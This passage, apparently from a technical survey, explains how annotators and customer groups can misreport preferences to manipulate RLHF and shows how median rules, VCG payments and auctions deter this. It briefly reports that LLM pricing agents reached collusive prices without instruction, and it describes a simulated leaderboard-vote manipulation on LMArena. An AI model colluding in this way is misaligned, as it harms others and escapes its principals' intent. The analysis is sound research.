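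The maximal lottery is not a random dictatorship, so some populations can manipulate it, but the three departments cannot. It always selects $X$ for them, and only users in D2 would prefer something else. Those users already rank $X$ last, so they cannot lower it further by misreporting.

### Strategic annotators

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to training data. Each of $k$ annotators values an answer by a weighted sum of its features, with personal weights $\theta_i$, and labels $n$ comparisons chosen by the developer. An honest annotator's labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula with their true weights. A strategic annotator labels as if they had different weights, to try to steer the policy towards answers they actually prefer. The developer wants to maximise the annotators' average utility.

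Their examples show that fitting a separate reward model to each annotator does not prevent manipulation. Suppose answer $a$ has half a unit of detail and half a unit of warmth, while $b$ has three quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. The first annotator cares only about detail and so prefers $b$. They pretend to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, so the two cancel out in $a$ and it appears worthless to them.

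- Zhong and colleagues' "pessimistic" method maximises a cautious estimate of average welfare, which with unlimited data is the average itself. If the second annotator cares only about warmth, honest reports give $a$ a total of 1 and $b$ a total of 0.75. The lie cuts the total for $a$ to 0.5, so $b$ wins.
- MaxMin-RLHF looks at the worst-off annotator. If the second annotator gives detail and warmth a weight of one half each, the lowest utility is 0.5 for $a$ and 0.375 for $b$. The lie makes the lowest utility for $a$ zero, so $b$ wins again.

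Maximin is especially easy to exploit because it helps whoever seems worst off. In the departments example, the maximin mixture gives each department a utility of 0.4825. If D1 claimed that $Y$ and $Z$ were worth nothing to it, the mixture would change to 44 per cent $X$, 26 per cent $Y$ and 30 per cent $Z$. D1's true utility would rise to 0.69, while the utilities of the other two departments would fall to 0.44.

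A single liar can make the average-welfare method choose an answer that is much worse for everyone else. For example, 100 annotators might each give accuracy a weight of 0.01, while one more cares only about humour. One answer has a unit of accuracy, and the other has 1.01 units of emoji and a trace of humour. Nobody cares about emoji, but the humour lover reports a weight of 1 for them, the maximum the developer allows. The second answer then wins with a reported total of 1.01 against 1. The liar gains a trace of humour, and the other 100 annotators get nothing they value. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the same trick can destroy almost all the achievable welfare for any number of annotators.

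This attack works only because the honest annotators' preferences are weak compared with what the liar may claim. Rescaling everyone's weights to the same length would prevent it, since the 100 honest annotators would then outweigh the one liar. But rescaling also discards accurate information about how much people care.

### The price of honesty

A strategyproof method would stop all such lies, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that its average welfare can be as low as $1/k$ of the best achievable, even with unlimited data. Their proof gives each answer its own feature, so that the annotators' weights can express any ranking. Every annotator values their favourite answer at 1, their second choice at slightly less and the rest at almost nothing. For these annotators, a strategyproof training method that always settles on one answer acts as a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite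 theorem, such a rule either lets a single annotator decide the outcome or can never select more than two of the answers.

If the method is a dictatorship, the dictator's favourite may be everyone else's last choice, and the dictator's second choice may be everyone else's favourite. The method then picks the dictator's favourite, for a total utility of about 1, although the second choice would give almost $k$. If only two answers can ever win, everyone may rank two other answers first and second, which leaves both possible winners nearly worthless to everybody.

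For randomised methods, the proof uses a population in which each annotator has a different favourite but all share the same second choice, out of very many alternatives. The proof treats every rule that uses one ballot as a dictatorship, but Gibbard's theorem also allows a rule that picks a person at random and tosses a coin between their top two answers. This rule would choose the shared second choice half the time. Giving each annotator many near-equal favourites above the shared choice appears to fix the proof.

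The bound of $1/k$ is also achievable if no utility is negative. A uniform random dictatorship gives each annotator their favourite with probability $1/k$ and never gives them negative utility, so its expected total utility is always at least $1/k$ of the best possible total. With hundreds of annotators that guarantee is nearly useless, though few real populations resemble the worst case.

### Taking the median

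To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and replace the average of the annotators' weights with the median, which no annotator can move towards what they want by lying. Suppose five annotators give detail weights of −2, −1, 1, 3 and 4. The median is 1, so the policy should provide as much detail as possible. The annotator at −1 would like less, but claiming −100 would leave the median at 1, whereas it would lower the average from 1 to about −19. Claiming a positive weight would not help either, since it could only leave the median unchanged or raise it.

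With several features, this argument needs the strong assumption that the average feature levels policies can achieve form a box, meaning that a policy can set each feature's level independently of the others. The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum or minimum according to the sign of its median weight, so each feature becomes a separate vote between two options. Real features are seldom this independent. For example, an answer can't easily be both very detailed and very short. The $1/k$ proof doesn't meet the assumption either, because using one answer more often means using another less.

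The developer sees labels, not weights, so the full algorithm also has to allow for estimation error:

1. Fit each annotator's weights to their own comparisons.
2. Find a range of plausible weights around each fit. Its size shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features.
3. For every combination of plausible weights, take the median across annotators, one feature at a time.
4. Choose the policy whose lowest value over all these medians is highest.

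Estimation error can flip the sign of a median, which leaves a small incentive to lie. With probability at least $1-\delta$, annotator $i$ gains at most

$$C\,\kappa_i\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ is a constant. The factor $\kappa_i$ is small when the annotator's comparisons give good information about every policy that some report might bring about. Guarantees for ordinary training need good information only about the best policy. An annotator may still exaggerate a weight without changing its sign, to protect it against estimation error, but this does not weaken the guarantee on average welfare.

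If everyone is honest, the loss of average welfare is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; k\,\kappa^*\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how poorly the least informative annotator's data cover the best policy. More annotators reduce the first term but increase the second. To keep the second from growing when the number of annotators doubles, each of them must label four times as many comparisons, which makes eight times as many in total.

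The first term also depends on the median approaching the average as more annotators join. It does so when tastes are symmetric, but may not when they are lopsided. If 70 per cent of people give a feature a weight of 1 and 30 per cent give it −3, the average is −0.2 and the median is 1, however many people take part. The method would then maximise a feature that lowers average welfare. The sign estimator fails in the same kind of population. Kleine Buening and colleagues support the algorithm with proofs but no experiments.

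### Menus and votes on single requests

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* leaves estimation aside and examines which rules are strategyproof when people report their weights. It describes each model by its impact vector, which summarizes how much of each feature people receive. A rule is strategyproof exactly when the other participants' reports determine a menu of impacts for you, and the rule picks the one you like best according to your own report. Lying can't add anything to the menu, so it can't get you anything you like better. Conversely, if a rule is strategyproof, your menu is the set of impacts you could get by changing your report.

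The Borda count fails this test. When D2 and D3 are honest, D1 can make any of the three styles win by choosing a suitable ranking. All three are therefore on its menu, yet its honest ranking gets it $Y$ instead of its favourite, $X$.

One family of rules that resist misreporting takes a separate vote on each request. The model has two possible answers to every request, and each person's report counts only as a vote for one of them. Any voting rule works if an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely. The rule could be a simple majority, a two-thirds majority with a default, or a random choice in proportion to the votes, and it can differ between requests. People can't exaggerate, because a vote doesn't show how strongly they prefer an answer. Each person's welfare is a sum over requests, so voting honestly on each one is best for them overall. Like the median rule, these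 rules avoid the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem by splitting the decision into separate choices between two options. They don't specify who picks the two answers.

Random dictatorship belongs to this family. It draws one person at random to decide everything. Drawing a new person for each request gives the same expected welfare and amounts to choosing each answer with probability proportional to its votes.

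A direct implementation would need a separately tuned model for every person. The paper proves that one set of parameters can give every person the same expected welfare as the lottery. Each person's ideal model has an impact vector, and the average of these vectors lies in the region of achievable impacts because that region is convex. The developer can solve for parameters that produce this average, or come as close to it as they like if it lies on the region's edge. The single model matches the lottery's welfare over all requests together, but it may answer particular requests differently.

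Random dictatorship ignores how much people care, and its worst-case loss is unlimited. Suppose 99 people prefer answer $B$ by 1 unit each and one person prefers $A$ by 150 units. Always giving $A$ yields a total 25.5 units higher than a coin toss would. Random dictatorship gives $A$ only once in 100 times, so its total is about 25 units lower than the coin toss. The general theorem is that, for any fixed chances of being drawn and any fraction, however small, some population gets less than that fraction of the best achievable gain.

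This does not contradict the $1/k$ guarantee, because the two results use different zero points for welfare. The guarantee assumes that no utility is negative, whereas here anyone who does worse than under a coin toss has negative welfare. The measured losses of 15.7 to 41.8 per cent were much smaller than the worst case. The paper also proves that the loss is small when individual preferences are close to the average. When choices were nearly free of noise, welfare varied less between people than under pooled training or the highest-average policy.

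### When pooled training is strategyproof

Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that existing RLHF methods are open to manipulation. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that pooled RLHF is strategyproof in the limit of noiseless labels. The two results don't conflict, because they concern different methods and different assumptions about labels.

The methods in Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples fit a reward to each annotator and then combine the rewards, so the strength of a reported preference counts directly. In pooled training, strength matters only through how consistently someone labels. At a choice sharpness of $\beta = 10$, an honest user in D1 picks $Y$ over $Z$ 73 per cent of the time, and would have more influence over this pair by picking $Y$ every time. The impact paper proves that with noisy labels a user always gains by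 exaggerating in this way, and always gains slightly more by exaggerating more, so pooled training is not strategyproof at any finite sharpness. Without noise, everyone already labels with complete consistency, so nobody can exaggerate. As choices become sharper, the difference between pooled training and the strategyproof rule shrinks exponentially.

D1's lie about $Y$ helped it under pooled training with noiseless choices, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes a different use of the fitted scores. The theorem assumes that the model always chooses between two given answers, with the probabilities that the scores predict, and that the same mix of requests appears in training and in use. Under these assumptions, pooled training gives everyone the welfare of a random dictatorship. If the three pairs of styles are equally common, D1's average gain over a coin toss is then 0.030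 when it is honest and 0.017 when it lies, because the lie only makes the model choose $Z$ over $Y$ more often.

The lie raises D1's utility when tuning favours the top-scoring answer strongly enough. The table shows D1's utility when the policy can use all three styles and the starting model uses them equally often.

| Policy | D1 honest | D1 lies about $Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| KL weight $\lambda = 1$ | 0.660 | 0.656 |
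| KL weight $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Always the top-scoring style | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The lie slightly hurts D1 at $\lambda = 1$ but raises D1's utility by more than half at $\lambda = 0.1$. Strong tuning therefore creates a reason to lie, and it can also erase a minority's share of the answers. The theorem does not cover a policy tuned this way, so it gives little reassurance about pooled training as developers usually do it.

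### Misreporting in practice

Neither of these papers looks for annotators who actually misreport. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that annotators might do so to promote narratives they favour, but cite no case. The incentive surely depends on who does the labelling. A contractor who will never use the model has little to gain, and one of several hundred annotators has little influence. A department that supplies 40 per cent of the comparisons and uses the model every day has a reason to misreport and enough influence to affect the model.

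A developer would also find it hard to prove that anyone had lied. A user in D1 who ranks $Y$ last looks just like a user in D3, who really dislikes it. InstructGPT's contractors often disagreed about the same comparison, so false labels could easily pass as taste or carelessness.

Public leaderboards are a related case, because voters may have a stake in the models they judge. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) simulates manipulation using data from LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena. In one attack, the manipulator finds the language in which a favoured model ranks highest against its rivals and submits prompts only in that language. The simulation copies existing comparisons in that language to add as many as 10,000 votes, about a tenth of the dataset. If someone later reuses the prompts to test new models, the results will also favour models similar to the manipulator's choice.

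The added votes can all be truthful, since the manipulator gains by choosing the requests. The strategyproof rules above don't prevent this, because their proofs assume a fixed set of requests.

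## Payments that make groups report truthfully to a fine-tuning service

Rules that discourage lying without using payments mostly do so by ignoring how strongly people feel. A provider that charges its customers can instead ask them to report the strength of their preferences, and set the charges so that exaggeration is unprofitable. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) worked out such a scheme in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* for a company that sells fine-tuning as a service. Its customers are groups, such as the departments of one company or the hospitals of one city, that want broadly the same model with different emphases and would find separate models too expensive.

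The service runs in four steps:

1. The provider announces a training rule and a payment rule.
2. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. The provider cannot check either.
3. The provider trains one policy on the reports, and every member of every group uses it.
4. Each group pays a one-off bill, which the payment rule calculates from all the reports.

A group's utility is the value that its members get from the policy minus its bill, so value and money share one unit. Write $N_g$ for the number of members of group $g$ and $U_g(\pi)$ for the average utility of each. The training rule chooses the policy that maximises

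$$W(\pi) = \sum_g N_g\,U_g(\pi) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

This objective is utilitarian welfare with the usual KL penalty, although the results also cover other penalties on distance from the starting model. It adds up users' rewards instead of averaging them, so with 100 users, $\lambda = 10$ here has the same effect as $\lambda = 0.1$ would with an average.

### Why groups exaggerate

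Suppose the provider charges nothing and trains without a penalty. The total utility of the three departments is 62.5 for $X$, 48.5 for $Y$ and 46 for $Z$, so the provider trains for $X$ if all three report honestly. This gives D2's 45 users a total utility of 13.5. If D2 instead reports utilities of 0 for $X$, 1 for $Y$ and 0.5 for $Z$, the reported total rises to 66.5 for $Y$ and falls to 49 for $X$. The provider then trains for $Y$, which gives D2 a true utility of 27.

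A KL penalty makes the policy respond gradually to reports, and then nearly every group can gain by lying. Sun and colleagues prove that if a group values at least two answers differently and gives none of them a value of zero, some false report beats the truth whatever the other groups say. The group only has to understate its least favourite answer. They assume that every answer keeps some probability after training, which a KL penalty ensures. If the group's lowest value is already zero, this lie is unavailable, but others usually work. For the KL penalty, their condition comes down to a simple formula. Let $\hat u_g(y)$ be the value that the group reports for answer $y$, and $u_g(y)$ the true value. Then

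$$\frac{\partial U_g(\pi)}{\partial \hat u_g(y)} = \frac{N_g}{\lambda}\,\pi(y)\,\big(u_g(y) - U_g(\pi)\big).$$

A group therefore gains by overstating any answer that it likes better than the policy's average output, and by understating any answer that it likes less. If reports must lie between 0 and 1, only a group whose true values are all 0 or 1 has no room to do this. (A group that likes all answers equally has no reason to.)

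### Charging a group for what it costs the others

The remedy comes from auctions. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the example of a bidder who values an item at 10 when the best rival bid is 7. Bidding 10 wins the item for 7, a surplus of 3. Bidding 12 has the same result, and bidding 5 loses the item. The bid determines whether the bidder wins but doesn't affect the price they pay, so they gain nothing by misstating their value.

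The price of 7 is also what the winner's presence costs the rival, who would otherwise have had the item. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which three economists developed between 1961 and 1973, applies this idea to any collective decision that maximises total value. Sun and colleagues adapt it to include the penalty. Let

$$W_{-g}(\pi) = W(\pi) - N_g\,U_g(\pi)$$

be the objective without group $g$'s own value. It still contains the KL penalty. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that the provider trains on all the reports, and $\pi_{-g}$ the policy that it would have trained if group $g$ had stayed away. The group pays

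$$p_g = W_{-g}(\pi_{-g}) - W_{-g}(\pi^*).$$

The first term is the best the provider could have done for everyone else, and the second is what everyone else gets now. The bill can't be negative because $\pi_{-g}$ is by definition the best policy for $W_{-g}$.

To see why honesty is optimal, suppose that some report by group $g$ leads to a policy $\pi$. The group's utility is then

$$N_g\,U_g(\pi) - p_g = \big[N_g\,U_g(\pi) + W_{-g}(\pi)\big] - W_{-g}(\pi_{-g}) = W(\pi) - W_{-g}(\pi_{-g}),$$

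where $W$ contains the group's true utilities. The last term depends only on the other groups' reports. The group therefore wants the provider to choose the policy that maximises $W$ for its true utilities, and an honest report makes the provider do exactly that. The argument holds for any reports by the others, and it covers the reported number of members as well as the reward model.

Without a penalty, the departments' bills are easy to work out.

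| Department | Others' best total without it | Others' total under $X$ | Pays | Value of $X$ to it | Value minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 30 (from $Z$) | 22.5 | 7.5 | 40 | 32.5 |
| D2 | 49 (from $X$) | 49 | 0 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| D3 | 53.5 (from $X$) | 53.5 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Only D1 pays, because only D1's presence changes the outcome. Without it, the provider would have trained for $Z$.

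Lying now leaves D2 worse off. The lie still switches the policy to $Y$ and raises D2's value by 13.5, to 27. But the other departments get 21.5 from $Y$ instead of 49 from $X$, so D2 pays the difference of 27.5. Its utility is then −0.5, compared with 13.5 for an honest report. This loss of 14 equals the drop in total welfare, from 62.5 to 48.5. Under the scheme, any lie changes a group's utility by the same amount as total welfare, because the two differ only by a term that the group cannot affect.

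With a penalty, every department moves the policy a little, so each one pays. If the starting model uses the three styles equally often and $\lambda = 10$, the tuned policy gives $X$ 70 per cent of the time, and the bills are 5.7 for D1, 1.2 for D2 and 0.4 for D3. Even a sole customer would pay $\lambda$ times the distance it moved the policy from the starting model.

### How much freedom the provider has over prices

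Sun and colleagues prove that, for this training rule with a KL penalty, all payment rules that make groups report truthfully are nearly the same. The provider can raise or lower a group's bill only by an amount that the group's own report does not affect.

The proof compares two similar reports. Whichever one is true, the group must not gain by submitting the other. This confines the difference between the two payments to an interval, which narrows to zero width as the reports approach each other because the policy changes smoothly with the reports. Adding up the differences over many small steps then determines the difference between the payments for any two reports. Group size changes by whole members, so small steps cannot connect a report of 40 members to one of 41. The proof connects them through a report of complete indifference, for which the stated size does not affect the policy.

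The theorem rules out some natural pricing schemes. A flat fee for each reported user would give groups a reason to understate their size, so a provider that wants to charge per user has to count the users itself. Nor can the provider simply pass D1's 7.5 on to D2 as compensation for getting its least favourite style. D2 could report 0.2 for $X$ and 0.7 for $Y$, which would leave $X$ in first place but double D1's bill to 15. (D2 could do this out of spite even without the compensation, since its own bill would stay at zero.)

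The total can also rise or fall only so far. An indifferent group has no effect on the policy and owes nothing under the VCG formula, so a provider that never wants to pay its customers must charge every group at least the VCG amount. But adding a surcharge can drive groups away. Sun and colleagues construct a case where the starting model almost never gives a group's preferred answer and all the other groups oppose that answer. Taking part is then worth almost nothing to the group, so even a small surcharge would leave it worse off than having no model.

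### Errors in rewards and in training

The proof that groups report truthfully assumes that the provider trains on exactly the reward model the group submits and that training finds the best policy, but neither assumption quite holds in practice.

Sun and colleagues prove that if the reward used in training never differs from the reported reward by more than $\varepsilon$, and the errors are independent across groups, then no group can expect to gain more than $2N_g\,\varepsilon$ by misreporting its reward model. With errors of up to 0.05, D2 in the example could expect to gain at most 4.5, compared with the 13.5 it has at stake. They suggest that a group will not bother to lie if working out a profitable lie costs more than the bound.

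VCG can also lose its truthfulness guarantee when training is incomplete and the provider reaches only a nearly optimal policy. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024) reject VCG for this reason in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*. By the derivation above, a group's utility equals total welfare minus a constant, so a lie can gain at most the amount by which honest training falls short of the best possible welfare. Nobody can measure this shortfall directly for a large model, but better training reduces it.

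Most groups also have no reward model to hand over. They have members who can compare answers. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, start from comparisons in a different setting, where a planner divides a task among participants who each bear a private cost. Their example is an electricity grid that pays households to shift their consumption. The planner asks each household $K$ questions of the form "would you rather do this or that?", fits a Bradley–Terry model to its answers, and calculates VCG payments from the fitted costs. If costs are weighted sums of $d$ features, the gain from lying is with probability at least $1-\delta$ no more than about

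$$d\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{K}},$$

ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors. An honest household can also end up out of pocket, by at most the same amount. Four times as many questions halve both figures. The planner needs only $d(d+1)/2$ different comparisons, which it can repeat, so 55 are enough for ten features, however many ways there are to divide the task.

This result assumes the planner knows every participant's choice sharpness. Without that knowledge, a fine-tuning provider would again mistake consistent labelling for strong preferences. It would give a consistent group too much influence and overcharge the other groups for their effect on that group.

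### The cost of working out the bills

To bill group $g$, the provider needs $\pi_{-g}$, the policy it would have trained without that group. Finding this policy takes a separate full training run for each group. Counting the run that includes every group, three departments require four runs, and twenty groups would require twenty-one. Sun and colleagues propose two shortcuts that search a smaller set of policies.

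**Saved checkpoints.** Developers usually save copies of the model at intervals during training. The provider can search these for the one that best serves everyone except group $g$. This needs no further training, and the bill still can't be negative, since the final model is among the candidates. But the group's own report influenced the run that produced the copies, so honesty is no longer strictly optimal. Sun and colleagues argue that this dependence is too complicated to exploit in practice. The bills will also tend to be too low. In the example, a run that starts from an even mixture of styles and moves towards $X$ never comes close to $Z$, the style the others would have chosen without D1. The best saved copy for them is the starting model, which is worth 27, so D1 pays 4.5 instead of 7.5.

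**Short training runs.** The provider can instead train a model for the other groups and stop early. This run does not use group $g$'s report, so the group still can't affect the first term of its bill, and honesty remains optimal. But the half-trained model may serve the others worse than the final model does, in which case the bill is negative and the provider must pay the group. Suppose the short run without D2 stops at an even split between $X$ and $Z$. The others would get 36.25 from that policy and 49 from the final one, so the provider would have to pay 12.75 to D2.

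Only a close approximation would avoid these problems. The limits on surcharges imply that any payment rule that keeps groups honest, never pays them, and never leaves them worse off than if they got nothing must charge almost the same as VCG in some cases. Sun and colleagues leave open how much must be sacrificed to use a rule that needs less computation.

### Experiments

Sun and colleagues tested the scheme on Llama-2 7B with two groups at a time. In one test, the first group cared about harmlessness and the second about humour. The other test used summaries of Reddit posts, with one group caring about faithfulness to the original and the other about the overall quality of the summary. The groups' sizes were 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3. They used the "rewarded soups" method to avoid retraining the model for every combination of reports, and the provider chose among the merged models.

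One group then lied, either by multiplying its reported size by a factor $\alpha$ or by reporting a reward model equal to $b$ times its own plus $1-b$ times the other group's. With $b$ above 1, the second lie subtracts part of the other group's reward, so the lying group must know something about what the other group wants. Both lies gave the group a policy it liked better but also raised its payment, and in every setting its utility was highest when it told the truth.

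In a further test, a group of 4 members cared about helpfulness, a group of 5 about harmlessness and a group of 3 about humour. The table shows what happened when the helpfulness group misreported its size.

| Reported size ÷ true size | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the group | 0.00 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 3.54 | 4.00 |
| Value minus payment | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.43 | −1.83 | −2.51 |
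| Total welfare | 6.51 | 6.94 | 6.94 | 4.68 | 4.00 |

If the group claims to be three times its true size, the value it gets from the model almost quadruples, but its net value after the payment is well below zero. Claiming 1.5 times its true size has no effect, because the provider selects the same merged model.

These results were almost guaranteed, because the provider chose the best model from a list that the reports apparently did not alter and calculated the bills from the same list, so the proof of honesty applies exactly. The experiments do provide evidence that simple lies benefit groups when they aren't charged. They don't show how the scheme performs when training is imperfect, or when false reports also shape the models on the list.

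Sun and colleagues also simulated 100,000 cases with five groups and ten possible answers, in which one group misreported its preferences by shifting some value from its least favourite answer to its favourite. Shifting 0.1 gained the group 0.018 in value, but its utility fell by 0.0056 once it had paid its bill. Shifting 0.001 lowered its utility by only about 0.00001. The scheme therefore gives a group good reason to avoid large lies but hardly any reason to report its values precisely.

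### Where the scheme falls short

Sun and colleagues present the bills as a way to share the cost of training, but the formula has no term for that cost. D1's payment of 7.5 would have to cover four training runs. If all three departments had liked $X$ best, nobody would have paid anything, although training would have cost just as much. The provider could add a fixed fee, but it would have to set the fee without using the group's own report, and some groups might then leave.

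The guarantee of participation is also weak. It states that an honest group never ends up with less than zero, on the assumption that no answer has negative value. The proof in fact shows slightly more, since

$$W(\pi^*) - W_{-g}(\pi_{-g}) \;\ge\; W(\pi_{-g}) - W_{-g}(\pi_{-g}) = N_g\,U_g(\pi_{-g}) \;\ge\; 0,$$

so a group does at least as well as if it had stayed away and then used the others' model free of charge. But a real customer has better alternatives than that. D2 gets 13.5 from taking part. An untuned model that used the three styles equally often would give it 21, and a separate model tuned to its own taste would give it 27, before the cost of training.

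Sun and colleagues scale every reward model, in one version so that its highest value is 1, which stops a group from multiplying its rewards by ten. In the departments example, this scaling would also raise D1's bill to 12.5 and charge D3 2.5, because $Y$ would now win if D3 were absent. The scheme gives groups a reason to report truthfully only if a unit of scaled reward is worth the same amount of money to everyone. If good answers were worth twice as much to D1's users as the scaled rewards imply, D1 would do best to claim 80 users instead of 40.

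The construction works because total welfare is a sum, so the provider can subtract one group's share from it. Maximin and Nash welfare are not sums of this kind, and Sun and colleagues leave them aside. Whether payments can make groups report truthfully under such a rule depends on cyclic monotonicity, a condition Jean-Charles Rochet identified in 1987. It roughly requires that when a group changes its report, the policy moves towards the answers whose reported value has risen.

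With unscaled utilities, maximin fails this condition. If D1 halves all its reported utilities, it appears to be the worst-off department, and the maximin mixture changes to 64 per cent $X$ and 36 per cent $Y$. This raises D1's true utility from 0.48 to 0.82 per user. To deter this lie, the service would have to charge at least 0.34 more per user for the halved report. But a department whose utilities really were half of D1's would gain only 0.17 per user from the better mixture, so it would do better to double its report and pay the lower bill, and no price list can deter both lies. Nash welfare fails a similar test if D1 subtracts 0.3 from each utility and then halves the result. Scaling the rewards rules out the maximin example, but nobody appears to have settled whether payments could then work under maximin.

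Honest reporting is best for a group that acts alone, but groups can gain by colluding. Suppose D2 and D3 both report that $Y$ is worth 1 and the other styles nothing. $Y$ wins, and each department's lie reduces the other's bill, so D2 pays only 5 and D3 pays nothing. Compared with honest reporting, D2 gains 8.5 and D3 loses 7.5, so both are better off if D2 privately pays D3 8. Total welfare falls by 14, and D1 bears most of the loss. A single department can also gain by pretending to be several customers. If D1 registered as two customers with 20 users each and otherwise reported truthfully, $X$ would win even without one of them, so neither would pay anything.

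Groups might collude even without an agreement if they delegate their reports to language models. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that language models that set prices have arrived at prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude.

The scheme also treats each group as a single decision-maker, although the group's reward model comes from the labels of individual members. Park and colleagues apply payments to individual annotators, charging each a cost that depends on the probabilities they state. Annotators want the combined opinion to be close to their own, and the cost is designed so that an honest statement serves them best. Rawat points to peer prediction, an older family of methods that pay people according to how their answers relate to other people's. These methods can reward honest opinions even when nobody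 can check an answer against the truth.

### Auctions over single replies

A provider can also sell influence over individual replies without changing the model. Research on auctions for this influence mostly concerns advertising. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a resort and an airline that both want to appear in one advertisement for a holiday in Hawaii. Each has its own language model and submits a single number as its bid. To choose each token (a word or part of a word), the auction averages the models' probabilities, weighted by their bids, and samples from the result.

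The price works as in a second-price auction. For a given random draw, an advertiser whose bid changes the token pays the lowest bid that would have changed it, and otherwise pays nothing. Suppose two advertisers always want different tokens and each bids 1. Each gets its choice half the time, and its expected payment is $\ln 2 - \tfrac12$, or about 0.19, per token.

This works only if a higher bid always brings the output closer to what the advertiser wants. Averaging the probabilities has this property, but averaging their logarithms does not. For example, two advertisers' models might both give one token a probability of 50 per cent, while one model gives the other two tokens 40 and 10 per cent and the other gives them 10 and 40. With equal bids, averaging the logarithms raises the first token to 56 per cent, although both advertisers want 50.

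Dütting et al. assume that the auctioneer knows each advertiser's model, so only the bids can be false. They consider it implausible that an advertiser could gain by distorting its token probabilities. Sun et al. and Soumalias et al. both treat falsely reported preferences as the main problem. Soumalias et al. add that paying by the token is risky because an advertiser may pay for most of a sentence and then lose the word that contains its name.

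Their own auction, MOSAIC, works on whole replies. It samples a number of candidates, asks each advertiser how much it values each one, and draws the final reply with a probability proportional to the exponential of the total value divided by $\lambda$, corrected for how the candidates were sampled. This comes ever closer to the policy that KL-penalised training would produce as the number of candidates grows. Honesty is optimal even with few candidates, because the draw is exactly optimal for the candidates on the list. An advertiser's expected utility is

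$$\lambda \log\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{-i}}\big[e^{\,r_i(y)/\lambda}\big],$$

where $r_i(y)$ is the value of reply $y$ to advertiser $i$, and $\pi_{-i}$ is the distribution over the same candidates without the advertiser's influence. A group in the fine-tuning service gets the same expression, with $N_g u_g$ in place of $r_i$, if training reaches the exact optimum.

In tests with 50 user questions and two advertisers for each, 20 candidates were enough to come close to the estimated optimum, as long as the prompt used to generate them mentioned the advertisers. The procedure took about as much computation as five ordinary replies. This extra computation is needed for every question, whereas a training service does its extra runs only once.

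Soumalias and colleagues are also more cautious about participation. An advertiser may dislike a reply and so assign it a negative value. They show that no auction that makes truthful reporting optimal and converges to the optimal policy can guarantee every advertiser a utility of at least zero. MOSAIC gives that guarantee, on average over the random draw, only to advertisers who assign no candidate reply a negative value.

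## One shared model or several

Under every rule so far, the departments share one model. Sharing saves training costs, but a group can lose more from the compromise than it saves. In the example, the provider trains the shared model for $X$, and only D2 would get better answers from its own model. D2's total utility would rise from 13.5 to 27, so it should leave if a second model costs it less than 13.5. D1 already gets its favourite style but pays 7.5 for its influence on the outcome, so it should leave if its own model costs less than 7.5. D3 gets its favourite style and pays nothing, so it has no reason to leave.

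### Training cost against compromise

Under the payment scheme, a group that weighs up leaving in this way also does what is best for everyone together. Let $V_g$ be the total value to group $g$ of a model tuned for it alone, and $c$ the cost of that model. Staying is worth $W(\pi^*) - W_{-g}(\pi_{-g})$ to the group, so it leaves when

$$c < V_g + W_{-g}(\pi_{-g}) - W(\pi^*).$$

The right side is the increase in total value when group $g$ gets its own model and the provider retrains the shared one for everyone else. For D1 this is $40 + 30 - 62.5 = 7.5$, which equals D1's bill. The entire increase comes from the other two departments switching to $Z$.

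This result no longer holds if the members split the training cost. Suppose every model costs $F$ and each department pays a third of the shared model's cost. D2 would pay an extra $\tfrac{2}{3}F$ to gain 13.5 by leaving, so it would leave whenever $F$ is below 20.25. But its departure raises total welfare only if $F$ is below 13.5, because the other two departments have to cover the third that D2 no longer pays.

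With many groups, the question becomes how to divide them into clusters $C$ that each share a model:

$$\max_{\text{divisions}}\; \sum_{C}\Big[\max_{\pi}\sum_{g \in C} N_g\,U_g(\pi)\Big] - F \times (\text{number of models}).$$

One shared model gives the three departments a total of 62.5. Two models, one for D1 and D3 and the other for D2, give 76. A third would add nothing, because everybody already has their favourite style. The loss from compromise grows with the number of users and how long they use the model, while the cost of training hardly depends on either, so sharing suits small groups with mild disagreements. With ten times as many users, D2's threshold would rise from 13.5 to 135.

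### What a second model costs

Full fine-tuning changes every parameter, so the provider has to store and run a complete copy of the model for each customer. Each copy of an eight-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, takes up 16 gigabytes of GPU memory, however few requests the customer sends.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this expense. It leaves each large matrix of weights $M$ as it is and trains a small addition, called an adapter:

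$$M' = M + AB,$$

where $A$ is tall and narrow and $B$ is short and wide. If $M$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 16, $A$ and $B$ together contain 131,000, or 0.8 per cent as many. At that ratio, an adapter for the whole eight-billion-parameter model takes about an eighth of a gigabyte.

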